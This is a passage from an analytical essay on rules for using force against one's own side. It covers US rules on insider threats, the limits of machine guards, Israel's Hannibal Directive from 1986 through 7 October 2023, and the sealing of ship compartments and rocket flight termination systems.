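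The Standing Rules do not authorize American troops to use force against fellow soldiers who are merely running away, because flight is not a use of force, even when it endangers others. A commander who wants to stop a retreat has to rely on orders, arrest and trial. Israel's Hannibal Directive addressed a different problem, that of fire that endangers soldiers whom an enemy is abducting, since those soldiers have not chosen to leave.

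### What a machine would have to judge

IFF replies, position reports and cameras that recognise uniforms indicate only which side someone is on. A machine guard that never fired on anyone in a friendly uniform would be useless against an insider or an enemy in a stolen uniform.

The Standing Rules also recognise the reverse case. Before firing at an aircraft in self-defence, US forces should consider that its crew may be defectors who need safe passage, or that hijackers may have taken control. In either case, the aircraft's markings do not reliably show what the people aboard want.

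A machine would have to infer intent from behaviour, which can be ambiguous. Under the 2016 directive, a person who is not pointing a weapon at anyone may still pose an imminent danger if, for example, he is "running for cover carrying a weapon". During a shooting on an army base, that could describe both the attacker and any armed soldier fleeing him.

It can also be hard to tell which of two soldiers pointing rifles at each other is the attacker and which is the guard who has just caught him. The right of self-defence can depend on who made the first unlawful threat, as Behenna's case showed. A camera that turned towards the soldiers after that threat would have missed it. A network of cameras might have recorded it, and a system using that recording could then identify the attacker more reliably than a person who had just run into the room.

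Surrender is harder to recognise in a comrade than in an enemy. An enemy soldier who drops his weapon and raises his hands gives a signal that both sides understand. For a comrade, the test under the Standing Rules is whether the hostile act or intent has ended. A man who lowers his rifle may have given up or be about to reload, or he may have been shooting at the real attacker and think the danger is over. A technician who steps back from a nuclear weapon may have given up on sabotaging it or may have already done so.

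A machine's one advantage over a human guard would be that it could order an armed man to put his rifle down and wait for an answer, since nobody dies if he shoots the machine. Much of a human guard's haste comes from the danger to himself. The advantage shrinks when other people are in the room, because waiting would then put their lives at risk.

Testing such a machine would also be difficult. Using the invented figures for Afghanistan, its designers would have to show that it misread fewer than one innocent meeting in 11,000 for even half its shots to be correct. They could film many innocent meetings, but they would have few recordings of real insider attacks. Actors could stage more, but they may not move like real attackers.

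Some of the rules would be much easier to automate. A lock that opens only for two authorised people already enforces part of the two-person rule without using force. A gun that shot every soldier who crossed a line on the map in the wrong direction would automate the work of barrier troops. It would be almost as simple to build, because it would fire without determining why the soldier had crossed.

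None of the published rules described here gives the decision to a machine. The Standing Rules leave the determination of hostile intent to the "best judgment" of commanders, and give the right of self-defence to commanders and members of the armed forces. The 2016 directive authorises "DoD personnel", defined as military personnel and civilian employees, to use force. The Air Force's two-person teams consist of certified individuals. If Corn is right that soldiers use force on the state's authority, the state might in principle give some of that authority to a machine, but it would have to do so expressly, and it has not done so in any of these rules.

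Unpublished rules might differ from the public ones. Much of the Standing Rules remains classified, and the Department of Defense did not post its *Security Policy for Protecting Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a controlled document, on its public website. A separate directive covers autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 text was still current in 2026, according to *DoW Directives*, the official list issued under the department's new name, the Department of War.

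## Israel's Hannibal Directive

Israel's Hannibal Directive was an order for troops who saw an enemy carrying off a comrade, when the fire that might stop the captors could also kill the captive. The captive had done nothing wrong, whereas under the US rules a soldier becomes a target for his own side because of what he does. The Israeli army (IDF) had such an order in some form from 1986 to 2016. Officers gave orders under the same name on 7 October 2023, when most of the captives were civilians.

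### How the order began

Israel freed about 4,700 prisoners in 1983 in return for six captured soldiers, and 1,150 in the Jibril exchange of 1985 in return for three. In June 1986, fighters from Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia movement, captured two Israeli soldiers in an ambush in southern Lebanon. Both men probably died in the attack, and Israel did not recover their bodies until 1996.

Israel Hayom reports that Yossi Peled, who headed the army's Northern Command, drafted the order with two colonels, Yaakov Amidror and Gabi Ashkenazi. It also reports that the order gained support because of the Jibril exchange. Military censors stopped the press from discussing the order until 2003. Officials said a computer had picked the name at random, although the Carthaginian general Hannibal is said to have poisoned himself rather than let the Romans capture him.

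The IDF has never published the full text of the Hannibal Directive. The writer Eyal Weizman quotes an opening line that required troops to stop a kidnapping by all means, "even at the price of striking and harming our own forces". The newspaper Maariv printed a longer version that was apparently in force in 2014. Under that version, soldiers were to call on the captors to stop, then open fire to bring them down. If a vehicle drove on, they were to fire deliberate, individual shots at the captors, even if this meant harming the captive. A note added that "everything should be done to stop the vehicle".

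The note undermines the instruction above it. A soldier who fires single shots at a driver is choosing whom to hit. If those shots fail and he must still do everything to stop the car, the next step might be a tank shell, which would kill both the driver and the captive.

### The written order and the oral one

Asa Kasher, a philosopher who wrote the IDF's code of ethics, explained the directive's official meaning in AFP's *Israel revokes policy on preventing capture of soldiers at all costs* (2016). Soldiers could accept "a certain risk" to a comrade's life to prevent his capture, but they could not use weapons in a way that would certainly, or even most probably, kill him. Benny Gantz, then chief of staff, had told commanders much the same in 2011.

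Many soldiers learned a harsher version of the directive. Avner Shiftan, an army doctor on reserve duty in southern Lebanon in 1999, heard briefings in which soldiers were ordered to kill any comrade captured by Hezbollah. Before the Gaza war of 2008–2009, Lieutenant Colonel Shuki Ribak told his battalion that none of its soldiers would be captured "at any price". He expected a captured soldier to blow up himself and his captors with his own grenade, and the unit to fire a barrage at any car carrying him away. When a recording of his remarks leaked, the IDF denied having a policy of killing captured soldiers.

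The journalist Amos Harel reported in 2011 that an "oral law" had developed alongside the written order, and that commanders up to brigade and division level supported it. Some of them thought it covered the use of tank shells and air strikes. A senior officer told Harel that aiming at a vehicle to kill the captive was "completely illegal".

The army's defenders call the oral version of the order a misunderstanding. Kasher told AFP that soldiers and commanders had misread the order for decades, and *New IDF orders to thwart soldier abductions replace misunderstood protocol* (Gross, 2017) gives the same explanation for why the army dropped it. The oral version probably did misread what the drafters wrote. But if commanders teach a misreading for decades and their superiors know about it, soldiers in the field will treat it as the order.

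The State Comptroller of Israel's *Operation "Protective Edge"* (2018), an official audit of the 2014 Gaza war, found that three different Hannibal orders were in force at once. The General Staff had amended its order in October 2013, with the Attorney General's approval, but two lower headquarters, Southern Command and the Gaza Division, each had their own. Officers could interpret the phrases about the value of a captive's life in different ways. None of the orders expressly mentioned the legal duties to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep harm to civilians proportionate. The IDF had no routine procedure for checking such orders and had not checked whether lower headquarters had adopted the amendment, so troops at the Gaza fence might have been following an order the Attorney General had not approved.

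### Who could give the order

On 25 June 2006 Hamas, the Palestinian movement that later took control of Gaza, captured Corporal Gilad Shalit near the Kerem Shalom crossing. An army inquiry found that commanders had declared Hannibal more than an hour after the capture, when Shalit and his captors were already well inside Gaza. The IDF then revised the order so that local field commanders could declare it without waiting for their superiors' approval.

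The change was a reasonable response to the delay. A capture can be over in minutes, so a general who takes an hour to give permission would be too late. But a local commander is in a poor position to judge the consequences of his order.

On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah captured two soldiers, Ehud Goldwasser and Eldad Regev, in a raid that killed three others. Under the Hannibal Directive, the army sent tanks and armoured carriers into Lebanon to cut off the captors. An explosive charge destroyed one tank and killed its crew of four, and another soldier died trying to recover their bodies. Aircraft attacked routes the captors might use. "If we had found them, we would have hit them," a senior official said, even if that meant killing the soldiers. Two years later, Hezbollah returned the bodies of Goldwasser and Regev.

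Shlomo Gazit, who ran Israeli military intelligence in the 1970s, objected that even "a corporal" could invoke a procedure with such consequences. He said Israel "was already at war" by the time the government met to decide how to respond to the raid. His objection holds even if the order is lawful and the commander applies it correctly, because an officer who decides to risk one captive's life may also be deciding whether to send other soldiers across a border, and perhaps whether his country goes to war.

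Commanders have also often been wrong or unsure about the captive. In October 2000, helicopters fired on 26 vehicles that might have been carrying three soldiers captured by Hezbollah. The officer who gave the order said he believed the men were already dead. In March 2016, two soldiers drove into the Qalandiya refugee camp in the West Bank by mistake and had to abandon their jeep. Commanders kept the directive in force for about half an hour, until troops had found both men. Nobody had captured either of them, but a 22-year-old Palestinian, Iyad Amr Sajdiyeh, died in the clashes.

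### Rafah, 1 August 2014

The most destructive known use of the order before 2023 came during a ceasefire in the 2014 Gaza war. On 1 August, Hamas fighters killed Israeli soldiers near Rafah, in southern Gaza, and dragged Lieutenant Hadar Goldin away. Colonel Ofer Winter gave the Hannibal order, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to reform controversial anti-kidnapping Hannibal Protocol*.

Gross describes tanks charging into inhabited neighbourhoods and bulldozers tearing down houses. Artillery, tanks and aircraft sealed off the area, reportedly firing at every vehicle that left it. An army inquiry counted about 1,000 bombs, missiles and shells in the first three hours, or one every 11 seconds. An infantry officer told Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, that the procedure was to "fire at every suspicious place that merges with a central route".

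The troops could direct almost all of this fire without seeing Goldin, because they were closing roads that his captors might use. He could have been on any of those roads or on none. The IDF later concluded that he had died in the fighting. Kasher told a conference that soldiers who misunderstood the directive had killed a comrade in the summer of 2014, and he implied that the comrade was Goldin. In 2016 he told AFP that he knew of no case in which Israeli soldiers had killed others to prevent their capture. The two statements are consistent only if those soldiers did not mean to kill their comrade.

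Most of the dead were residents of Rafah. Amnesty International counted at least 135 civilians, 75 of them children, and said there was strong evidence of war crimes, which Israel denies. The IDF at first put the death toll at about 40, including fighters. The Times of Israel reported that in August 2018 the army's top lawyer put the toll at 72 civilians, decided that nobody had targeted them deliberately and cleared the troops. IDF investigators also denied that the army had carried out the Hannibal procedure, but admitted that soldiers had used the phrase on the radio. This denial is hard to believe, because Winter gave the order and the fire that followed matches what soldiers say the order required.

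Arguments about the directive usually weigh the captive's life against the consequences of his capture. That comparison leaves out the Palestinians, who made up nearly all of the dead in Rafah.

### Revocation and the new orders

Gadi Eisenkot, the chief of staff, cancelled the directive in June 2016. Three orders replaced it on 1 January 2017. In peacetime, "True Test" covers abductions in the West Bank and "Tourniquet" covers those elsewhere outside Israel. "Shomer Nafsho" covers abductions anywhere during a war or other emergency.

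The new orders still allow troops to use a great deal of force. But Gross, who saw a copy, reports that troops must fire at the abductors "while avoiding hitting the captive", whereas the old orders accepted harm to the captive.

Gross also noticed that no new order dealt with an abduction inside Israel in peacetime, which is how the events of 7 October 2023 began. The emergency order would have applied as soon as somebody recognised an emergency. But officers under extreme pressure used the old order's name, which everyone knew, and this brought back the uncertainty about what that order meant.

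### The orders of 7 October 2023

That morning, fighters from Hamas and other groups broke through the Gaza fence, attacked bases, villages and a music festival, and killed about 1,200 people. They took about 250 captives, most of them civilians. Haaretz's *IDF Ordered Hannibal Directive on October 7*, an investigation from July 2024 based on documents and interviews with soldiers and officers, gives this sequence:

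- At 6:43 a.m. the Gaza Division's commander, Brigadier General Avi Rosenfeld, declared an invasion, which allowed him to use heavy fire inside Israel.
- At 7:18, after a lookout reported a kidnapping at the Erez border crossing, divisional headquarters ordered "Hannibal at Erez" and sent an attack drone. It repeated the order at 7:41.
- At 10:32 all battalions in the area received an order to fire mortars towards Gaza.
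- At 11:22 the division announced that "not a single vehicle can return to Gaza".
- At 2 p.m. troops received orders not to leave the border villages towards the west. A source in Southern Command said the aim was to make the fence area "a killing zone".

The army confirmed to Haaretz that troops had also used the procedure at the Re'im base and the Nahal Oz outpost. A drone attacked the Re'im base while Israeli commandos were fighting there, and Haaretz could not establish whether it hit any of them. A very senior source confirmed that Hannibal had been used but said that Rosenfeld had not used it. In February 2025 Yoav Gallant, who had been defence minister that day, told an interviewer that the order had gone out in some places and not in others, "and that is a problem".

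It is well established that officers gave Hannibal orders on 7 October, but not how many captives those orders killed. Haaretz says it does not know the number. Its Southern Command source said that nobody had knowingly attacked a vehicle with captives in it, but added that "you couldn't really know".

The air force issued its own order at about 9:30. Israel National News reports that its commander, Major General Tomer Bar, told pilots who had no other mission to "shoot at everything that moves" within a kilometre of the fence on either side. He gave the order without approval from the chief of staff or the government. According to Ynet's *Flying blind*, the air force's own inquiry found that the new rules allowed strikes even on targets suspected of holding hostages, and that senior air force commanders called this a "Hannibal Procedure". The Jerusalem Post's *IDF carried out Hannibal Directive,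 new 'Sword of Damocles' operation* says the air force used the directive at around 10:30, possibly because pilots were still carrying out the 9:30 order.

Bar had a reason for the order unrelated to captives. Thousands of attackers had crossed the fence, and Southern Command feared that tens of thousands more people might follow. Fire at the breaches kept some of them out, and a captive's death there would count as harm accepted in order to stop an invasion. But this reason applies only to people entering Israel. A car heading back to Gaza was no longer an immediate danger to the villages, so an order to let no cars return must have been meant mainly to stop the attackers from escaping or taking captives with them.

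A former commander of an Apache helicopter squadron told Zitun, in *'I saw my kibbutz burning'*, that while flying over Nahal Oz he received an order to kill anyone between the fence and the villages, especially people moving back towards Gaza. The order was based on a belief that no Israeli forces were in that area. Even if no soldiers were there, every captive being taken to Gaza had to cross it.

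The Jerusalem Post reports that many pilots were reluctant to fire at possible hostages even after the order. Ynet describes a drone operator who waited to strike a vehicle until the attackers had left it and he had confirmed that no hostages were inside.

### Whom Israeli fire hit

The clearest case is Efrat Katz, 68. Attackers took her from the village of Nir Oz with her daughter and two granddaughters, and drove them towards Gaza with other captives in a cart behind a tractor. Another captive in the cart said that a helicopter opened fire at about 11:30, some 150 metres from the border, and that Katz died on the spot. Arab News' *Israeli fire 'most likely' killed woman hostage on Oct 7* (2024) reports that in April 2024 an IDF investigation found that an Israeli helicopter had "most likely" killed her.

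According to The Jerusalem Post, investigators found that the army's surveillance systems could not detect that hostages were in the vehicle. Bar found no fault with the crew, who had acted "in compliance with the orders", according to a statement quoted in Al Jazeera's *Israeli fire 'most likely' killed woman taken captive on October 7*. Katz's death looks like fratricide from the crew's position, because they did not know they were shooting at a captive. But the orders in force allowed fire even when someone suspected that hostages were present, so for the commander who issued them, her death was accepted harm.

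The UN Commission of Inquiry's *Detailed findings on attacks carried out on and after 7 October 2023* (2024) goes further than the army on several points. The Commission found "strong indications" that Israeli forces had used the directive in several instances, and concluded that their fire had likely killed at least 14 Israeli civilians: Katz and 13 people in the village of Be'eri. However, Israel refused to let the Commission in or answer its questions. The Commission had never seen the directive and relied partly on interviews in the Israeli press.

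In one of these interviews, a tank crew said it had knowingly applied the directive, the only such case the Commission describes. Near Nir Oz, the crew saw two pickup trucks with many people standing in the back and what looked like a "pile of other people" beside them. The crew could not tell whether the people in the pile were alive. The commander had a "gut feeling" that some of his soldiers might be among them, but he fired anyway. He thought he had hit the first truck and missed the second. "Yes, I could have killed them," he said, "but I decided that this is the right decision." To his knowledge, he had killed no soldiers.

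The interview establishes what the commander decided and why, but not whether anybody died. The Commission also repeated a report in Haaretz that Southern Command had identified 77 wrecked cars hit by Israeli tanks, helicopters or drones. It is unknown how many had carried captives. The Commission could not confirm several reports that helicopters had fired at targets in the area of the music festival.

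Israel disputes most of the Commission's account of Be'eri. About 40 attackers were holding 15 civilians in the house of a resident, Pessi Cohen. One hostage came out with a militant commander who surrendered. At about 7 p.m., according to the Commission, Brigadier General Barak Hiram ordered a tank to fire at the house. He later told an interviewer that the order was to do so "even at the cost of civilian casualties". Thirteen of the remaining 14 hostages died, including twins aged 12. The Commission found that Hiram's forces had broken the rules on distinction, precaution and proportionality. It also noted that crossfire had killed at least some of the hostages in the garden, so tank shells did not kill all 13.

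The IDF's inquiry, *Battle of Kibbutz Be'eri* (2024), says that army, police and security service commanders, having exhausted negotiations, jointly decided to have the tank fire towards the area near the house to put pressure on the attackers. The forces broke in only after they heard shots inside and the attackers had said they would kill the hostages and themselves. The inquiry concluded that tank shells had harmed no civilians inside the building and that the attackers had probably murdered most of the hostages, but added that the team needed to review further findings. At a briefing the same day, the IDF's spokesman said that shrapnel had hit hostages outside the house and very likely killed one of them.

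Survivors and relatives have challenged parts of this. Yasmin Porat, the hostage who came out first, told Israeli radio that the gunmen had not threatened the captives and that Israeli police had started the gun battle. Cohen's daughter-in-law said that nobody had carried out autopsies. Without them, the cause of most of the deaths may never be certain. The army accepts that its fire most likely killed two captives that day, Katz and the hostage outside the house.

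Be'eri is also weak evidence that anyone applied the Hannibal Directive. Israeli forces had surrounded the house where the attackers held the hostages, and nobody was about to drive the hostages away. The army's account implies that commanders risked the hostages' lives in order to save them, while Hiram's quoted words suggest that he put ending the siege ahead of their safety. A commander could have made either decision without knowing about the directive.

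### Capture as a national problem

Shaul Mofaz gave the best-known argument for the directive in 1999, when he was chief of staff. He told an interviewer that, painful as it was to say, an abducted soldier is "a national problem", unlike a dead one. An enemy holding a live soldier can make demands on the whole country. In 2011 Israel freed more than 1,000 prisoners for Shalit alone. If some of them kill again, or if the exchange encourages further kidnappings, freeing the soldier may lead to more deaths than it prevents.

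There is some evidence that the directive made kidnappings harder. In 2019 Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian general who worked closely with Hezbollah, said that its fighters had to move captives to safety within minutes or even seconds, because Israel would fire on its own men. He had reason to make Hezbollah's raid of 2006 sound skilful. If he was right, the directive mainly made kidnappers quicker and did not stop them from capturing soldiers.

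Mofaz's argument is weak because the government controls much of the harm that follows a capture. No captor can force Israel to free 1,000 prisoners, and ministers can refuse a deal they think concedes too much. Refusing would be cruel to the captive and his family, but he would still be alive, and the government could change its mind or attempt a rescue. A shell that kills him in the first minutes removes these options. It also spares ministers a hard decision by sacrificing a soldier who had no say in it.

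Emanuel Gross, a law professor at the University of Haifa, rejected the directive. He argued that an order that knowingly permits soldiers' deaths is flagrantly illegal "even if the intentions were different", and that military lawyers should have reviewed it. The Attorney General's approval of the 2013 text partly answered his complaint about legal review. Taken literally, his first objection would make every order to attack illegal, because every such order knowingly permits some soldiers to die. It is more convincing when limited to deaths from their own side's fire. Courts have ruled in other cases on how far the law protects soldiers and citizens from the state that commands them.

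Kasher defended the written version of the directive, though he is often counted among its critics. He objected to the belief that a dead soldier is better than a captured one. "The value of a soldier's life is greater than that of preventing an abduction," he told AFP.

### Risking a death and intending it

The two versions of the order rank the possible outcomes differently. Firing at the captors can end in three ways: the soldier goes free, he dies, or the captors get away with him alive. Give freedom a value of 1 and death a value of 0, and let *c* be the value of captivity. Suppose that the captors will certainly escape if nobody fires, and that firing frees the soldier with probability *f* and kills him with probability *k*. Holding fire is then worth *c*, and firing is worth *f* + (1 − *f* − *k*) × *c*. Firing is better when

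*f* × (1 − *c*) > *k* × *c*

If captivity is worth half as much as freedom (*c* = 0.5), troops should fire only when they are more likely to free the soldier than to kill him. If *c* is 0.8, freeing him must be more than four times as likely as killing him. If *c* is 0.1, they may fire even when killing him is eight times as likely as freeing him. If *c* is below zero, meaning captivity is considered worse than death, firing is better however likely it is to kill him.

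Kasher keeps *c* above zero and adds a separate limit on *k*, since he forbids fire that would probably kill the captive, whatever the other odds. Mofaz's argument lowers *c*, because it holds that a soldier's captivity harms the nation and his death does not. If that harm is large enough, *c* becomes negative, and the written order becomes equivalent to the oral one with its wording unchanged. An order to stop a capture "by all means" doesn't specify *c*, so each commander has to choose a value. The State Comptroller found conflicting phrases about this value in the three orders of 2014.

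One way to test whether a soldier intends a captive's death is to ask whether the plan fails if the captive lives. A rifleman who shoots out a tyre and finds his comrade alive in the stopped car has succeeded. But an officer who wants to deny the enemy a live prisoner also succeeds if the captive dies. By this test, the tank commander near Nir Oz risked his soldiers' deaths but did not intend them, since he wanted to stop the trucks and would surely have been glad to find his men alive. Yet a tank shell fired at people in the back of a truck is much more likely to kill than free them. His choice makes sense only if he thought they were probably dead already, or if he considered captivity nearly as bad as death or worse.

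The distinction still holds under an order to use all means, but it gives the captive very little protection. A commander can honestly hope his soldier will live while choosing a weapon that will almost certainly kill the soldier. Kasher's limit on the probability of death protects the captive better, because it rules out the tank shell regardless of what the commander hopes.

Even this limit works badly when troops fire at many targets without knowing who is in them. One pilot told an Israeli interviewer that he chose targets where he thought the chance of hitting captives was low, "but it is not 100 percent". That may satisfy Kasher for a single shot. But suppose that one vehicle in 20 held a captive, independently of the others, and that Israeli forces hit 77 vehicles. The chance that at least one of those vehicles held a captive is about 98 per cent. Each pilot could therefore be acting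 within the limit even though the general's order sending them all to the fence was almost certain to lead to captives being hit.

The general therefore has to count the deaths that his order as a whole is likely to cause, and cannot rely on the low risk of each shot. He also has to count people who never agreed to be put at risk. A soldier who joins a combat unit might accept that his comrades may endanger him to prevent his capture. The State Comptroller describes the old orders as covering civilians as well, but a 68-year-old woman taken from her home had not agreed to that risk.

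The 2017 instruction to fire while avoiding the captive is a better rule for a soldier who can see the captive. The crew that killed Katz could not see her, and to follow the rule they would have had to treat every crowded vehicle heading for Gaza as if it might hold hostages. Some attackers would then have escaped into Gaza, some of them with living captives.

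## Sacrificing people aboard to contain a danger: sealed ship compartments and rocket destruct systems

The Hannibal Directive risked soldiers' lives to stop an enemy from abducting them. Ships' crews and launch-site staff face a similar choice when the danger is a fire, a flood or a rocket that has gone off course. Containment here means stopping such a danger from spreading, even if that harms the people closest to it. The deaths are accepted harm, because an officer who seals a burning compartment would much prefer it to be empty. Navies leave most of these decisions to people, while rocket ranges have begun to use computers to make theirs.

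### Closing a compartment

Steel walls called bulkheads divide a warship into compartments, so that flooding in one need not spread to the rest. Before battle the crew shut most of the doors and hatches, and opening one requires permission. If a collision or a shell then floods a compartment, it is already sealed, under an order the captain gave before anyone knew who would be trapped.

A crew fighting a fire also shuts off the ventilation and cools the surrounding bulkheads to keep the heat from igniting whatever is on the other side. If hoses fail, the crew can fill the compartment with gas. Carbon dioxide displaces the oxygen, and the concentration that puts out a fire also kills people. Freon and similar gases interrupt the chemical reactions in a flame and work in smaller amounts, but a large dose is dangerous too. The compartment then has to stay shut until it cools, because fresh air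 could restart the fire. This delays any search for someone left inside.

A fire in a magazine, where a ship stores its ammunition, can destroy the ship in an instant, so crews flood the magazine. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, Major Francis Harvey, mortally wounded in a gun turret of the British battlecruiser *Lion*, ordered his men to flood the magazine below. Historians credit him with saving the ship. Magazine explosions destroyed three other British battlecruisers that day, killing more than 1,000 men on each.

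The captain has the authority to seal or gas a compartment, and usually acts through a damage control officer, who collects reports from across the ship. But Harvey commanded only a turret, and a sailor beside a hatch with water pouring through it may have no time to call anyone.

Before releasing gas, officers should confirm that there is a fire, count the crew to find out who is missing, sound an alarm and give people time to leave. International rules for merchant ships require at least 20 seconds' warning in spaces where people work, and normally forbid automatic release.

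These checks take time, and people elsewhere in the ship may die because of the delay. Suppose a fire has trapped four sailors, 200 others are aboard, and leaving the hatch open for another minute gives each trapped sailor an even chance of escape. Waiting then saves two lives on average. If losing the ship would kill the other 200, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of losing the ship by less than one percentage point. An officer who has seen the fire may well think waiting adds more risk than that. But if the alarm is false, waiting adds no risk, so the most valuable check is whether there is a fire.

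### The *Losharik* fire

The Russian deep-diving submarine *Losharik* caught fire on 1 July 2019 while surveying the seabed. Fourteen sailors died from inhaling combustion products, according to a Defence Ministry statement in USNI News' *14 Sailors Die on Secretive Russian Nuclear Submarine* (2019). The Barents Observer reports that the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said the crew had brought a civilian out of the affected part of the vessel and that the hatch had been locked to keep the fire from spreading.

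Shoigu's reported remarks don't make clear who locked the hatch, on whose order or from which side. The men fighting the fire may have closed it behind the civilian, risking their own lives, or someone outside may have closed it, risking the lives of the men inside. *What We Know About Russia's Deadly Nuclear Sub Fire So Far* (The Moscow Times, 2019) quotes the ministry as saying that the 14 put out the fire "at the cost of their lives" to save their comrades and the vessel, which fits the first version better. Seven of the dead were captains of the first rank, so officers with enough authority to give the order were probably on the spot.

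Shoigu spoke within days of the fire, while officials were still investigating, and he had an incentive to describe the deaths as heroic. CBS News notes that President Putin had been criticized over the loss of the submarine *Kursk* in 2000. If Shoigu's account is accurate, though, the crew made one of the standard checks by evacuating a passenger who was not there to fight fires.

### The gas release on the *Nerpa*

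On 8 November 2008 another Russian submarine, the *Nerpa*, was on trials in the Sea of Japan when its fire-suppression system accidentally released its gas. Twenty people died, 17 of them civilians from the shipyard. The Russian news agency TASS reports that another 38 were poisoned by freon and tetrachloroethylene, an industrial solvent. The submarine was carrying 208 people, almost three times the normal number, according to RIA Novosti's *Jury Clears Two Men in Nerpa Submarine Disaster Retrial* (2013).

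Investigators blamed a petty officer, Dmitry Grobov, but accounts of what he did vary. Digges (2008), writing for the environmental group Bellona, cites a newspaper's source who said Grobov was suspected of entering false temperature data, which set off the system automatically. TASS later reported the investigators' allegation that he had been bored on watch and pressed the buttons that released the gas. If so, one sailor could gas the compartment without anyone else's agreement. In both accounts, nobody had to confirm that there was a fire or that the compartment was empty.

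A jury acquitted Grobov and the submarine's commander, Dmitry Lavrentyev, in September 2011. The military board of Russia's Supreme Court overturned that verdict in May 2012, but a second jury acquitted both men in April 2013, according to The Moscow Times' *Sailors Cleared in Nerpa Submarine Disaster* (2013). Prosecutors had accused Lavrentyev of failing to train his crew properly.

An opinion article on the site RusNavy blames the equipment and its suppliers. The writer says the system automatically released a triple dose into one compartment, when a single dose should have been enough to put out a fire, and that the gas was not the standard mixture. A solvent was involved in the victims' poisoning, which supports the second point. Even a well-designed rule for releasing gas would have relied on somebody filling the cylinders with the right substance, perhaps years later.

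### Why launch sites can destroy a rocket

A large rocket that comes down soon after launch is still full of propellant. US launch sites, known as ranges, therefore require a flight termination system, which stops the engines and breaks open the propellant tanks with explosive charges. The wreckage should then fall in an area the range has cleared. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Space Force Is Supporting NASA's Artemis II Mission* reports that nearly 200,000 people came to watch NASA's uncrewed Artemis I launch in 2022. Range staff include crowd size when they calculate the risk of a launch.

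For decades, officers on the ground watched the rocket's path and decided whether to "turn a key and destroy the rocket", as one safety chief put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* reports that they had three to five seconds to act, with about 2.5 seconds to decide after allowing time to send the command. That article promotes a commercial replacement for these officers, but a rough calculation supports its point about speed.

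Suppose that a rocket is 10 km up, climbing at 400 metres per second and heading out to sea at 300. For height *h*, upward speed *v* and gravity *g*, the time it would take to come down if its engines stopped, ignoring air resistance, is

(*v* + √(*v*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

or about 100 seconds. It would land some 30 km further out. Now suppose that a steering fault accelerates it sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the pull of gravity. Each second of this moves the landing point about 2 km sideways, so an officer who takes 2.5 seconds to decide has let it move 5 km, perhaps towards a town.

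On the Space Shuttle, this authority belonged to an Air Force range safety officer at Cape Canaveral, and neither NASA's flight controllers nor the crew could fire the charges. The officer had to send an "arm" command several times, wait one second and then send a "fire" command several times. The charges would have cut each booster's casing open along 70 per cent of its length. After the first four flights, the crew had no ejection seats and could not leave while the boosters were burning, so firing the charges then would almost certainly have killed them.

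An officer used the destruct system once on a crewed flight, in January 1986. *Challenger* had broken up 73 seconds after launch, and its two boosters were flying out of control. The officer destroyed them about 37 seconds after the breakup. By then they had separated from the wreckage of the Shuttle, so the command did not kill the crew. If an intact Shuttle had turned towards the Florida coast, the officer would have had to choose between killing the crew and endangering people on the ground.

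### A computer with the same authority

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System* reports that the first launch with an autonomous system was that of a Falcon 9 on 19 February 2017. The destruction of the rocket became a pre-authorised action, one that a machine carries out by itself under a rule that people fixed in advance. It works in these steps:

1. Before the flight, engineers draw limit lines that the rocket must not cross, write the rules for ending the flight, and load both into a unit on the rocket.
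2. During the flight, satellite navigation and motion sensors supply the rocket's position and speed to at least two processors.
3. The software works out where the rocket is heading, typically by estimating where it would land if its engines stopped.
4. It compares the result with the stored lines.
5. If the rocket breaks a rule, the unit sends the destruct command, and no person has to approve it.

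The US government developed and owns the software, according to NASA slides published by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA, 2019). The limits can change between launches while the basic software stays the same.

The arguments for the change include speed and cost. Brigadier General Stephen Purdy, then commander at Cape Canaveral, estimated that a launch with human destruct officers used about 16 range systems, compared with five for an autonomous rocket. Rules for the software developed more slowly than the technology. NASA's *Range Safety Group Sets Sights on Autonomous Flight Systems Policy* (2016) describes a meeting 15 months before that first launch, at which range specialists discussed the lack of any policy specifically on what flight safety software had to do.

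It is less clear whether the computer has had the authority to destroy a rocket carrying astronauts. It did not on Artemis II, NASA's first crewed flight to the Moon since 1972, which flew in April 2026, because the rocket was not designed to carry an autonomous unit. According to Defense One (2026), Space Force personnel would have decided whether to destroy the rocket in an emergency, and the range needed about 28 people at its consoles instead of the usual four or five. The Space Force has required autonomous units on new rockets since 2025, but the Artemis rocket is an older design.

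Crewed SpaceX Dragon flights are a more likely case, because they use Falcon 9. In SpaceX's uncrewed test of Dragon's escape system in January 2020, the Falcon 9 carried an autonomous unit to destroy the rocket if it survived, according to Supercluster. According to the UNOOSA slides, such a unit can either be the main termination system on crewed flights or only advise the crew. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains how to adapt the software for astronauts but does not name a flight that has used it. An autonomous unit was probably active on crewed Dragon flights, but these documents do not confirm it.

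### Protecting astronauts from the destruct system

A termination system can fail by not firing when the rocket threatens a town, or by firing when nothing is wrong. NASA (2023) warned in a technical bulletin that commercial units guard well against failing to fire but poorly against firing by accident. Their designers had followed range requirements, which protect the public and ground staff. The range therefore monitored the barriers against accidental firing only while people were near the rocket, because an accidental explosion in flight "threatens neither the public nor the launch-site ground crew". That reasoning is sound for an uncrewed rocket, but on a crewed one it leaves out the astronauts, who are the people most likely to die.

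Adding a second unit that can destroy the rocket on its own makes the public safer but increases the risk to the crew. Suppose that each unit fails to fire in one emergency in 1,000 and fires by accident on one flight in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will fail to fire in only one emergency in a million, but an accidental explosion becomes about twice as likely, at one flight in 500.

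To protect both, NASA wants barriers inside each unit, so that two separate faults cannot set off the charges. If three independent barriers each fail on one flight in 100, all three will fail together on one flight in a million. The 2024 bulletin describes a weaker general requirement, under which one fault must not destroy a crewed rocket. It also notes that many software errors in units on uncrewed rockets can directly cause the rocket's destruction, because the designers considered losing control of a rocket worse than destroying it.

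A deliberate destruct command needs a different safeguard, since the charges are supposed to fire. NASA's standard for crewed spacecraft, approved in December 2023, requires the command to start the crew's escape automatically, with a delay before the rocket explodes that is long enough for the escape to succeed. NASA lets each programme choose whether the "arm" or the "fire" command starts the escape. Using "arm" gives the crew more time to get away, but it could also end a flight even if the decision is then made not to fire.

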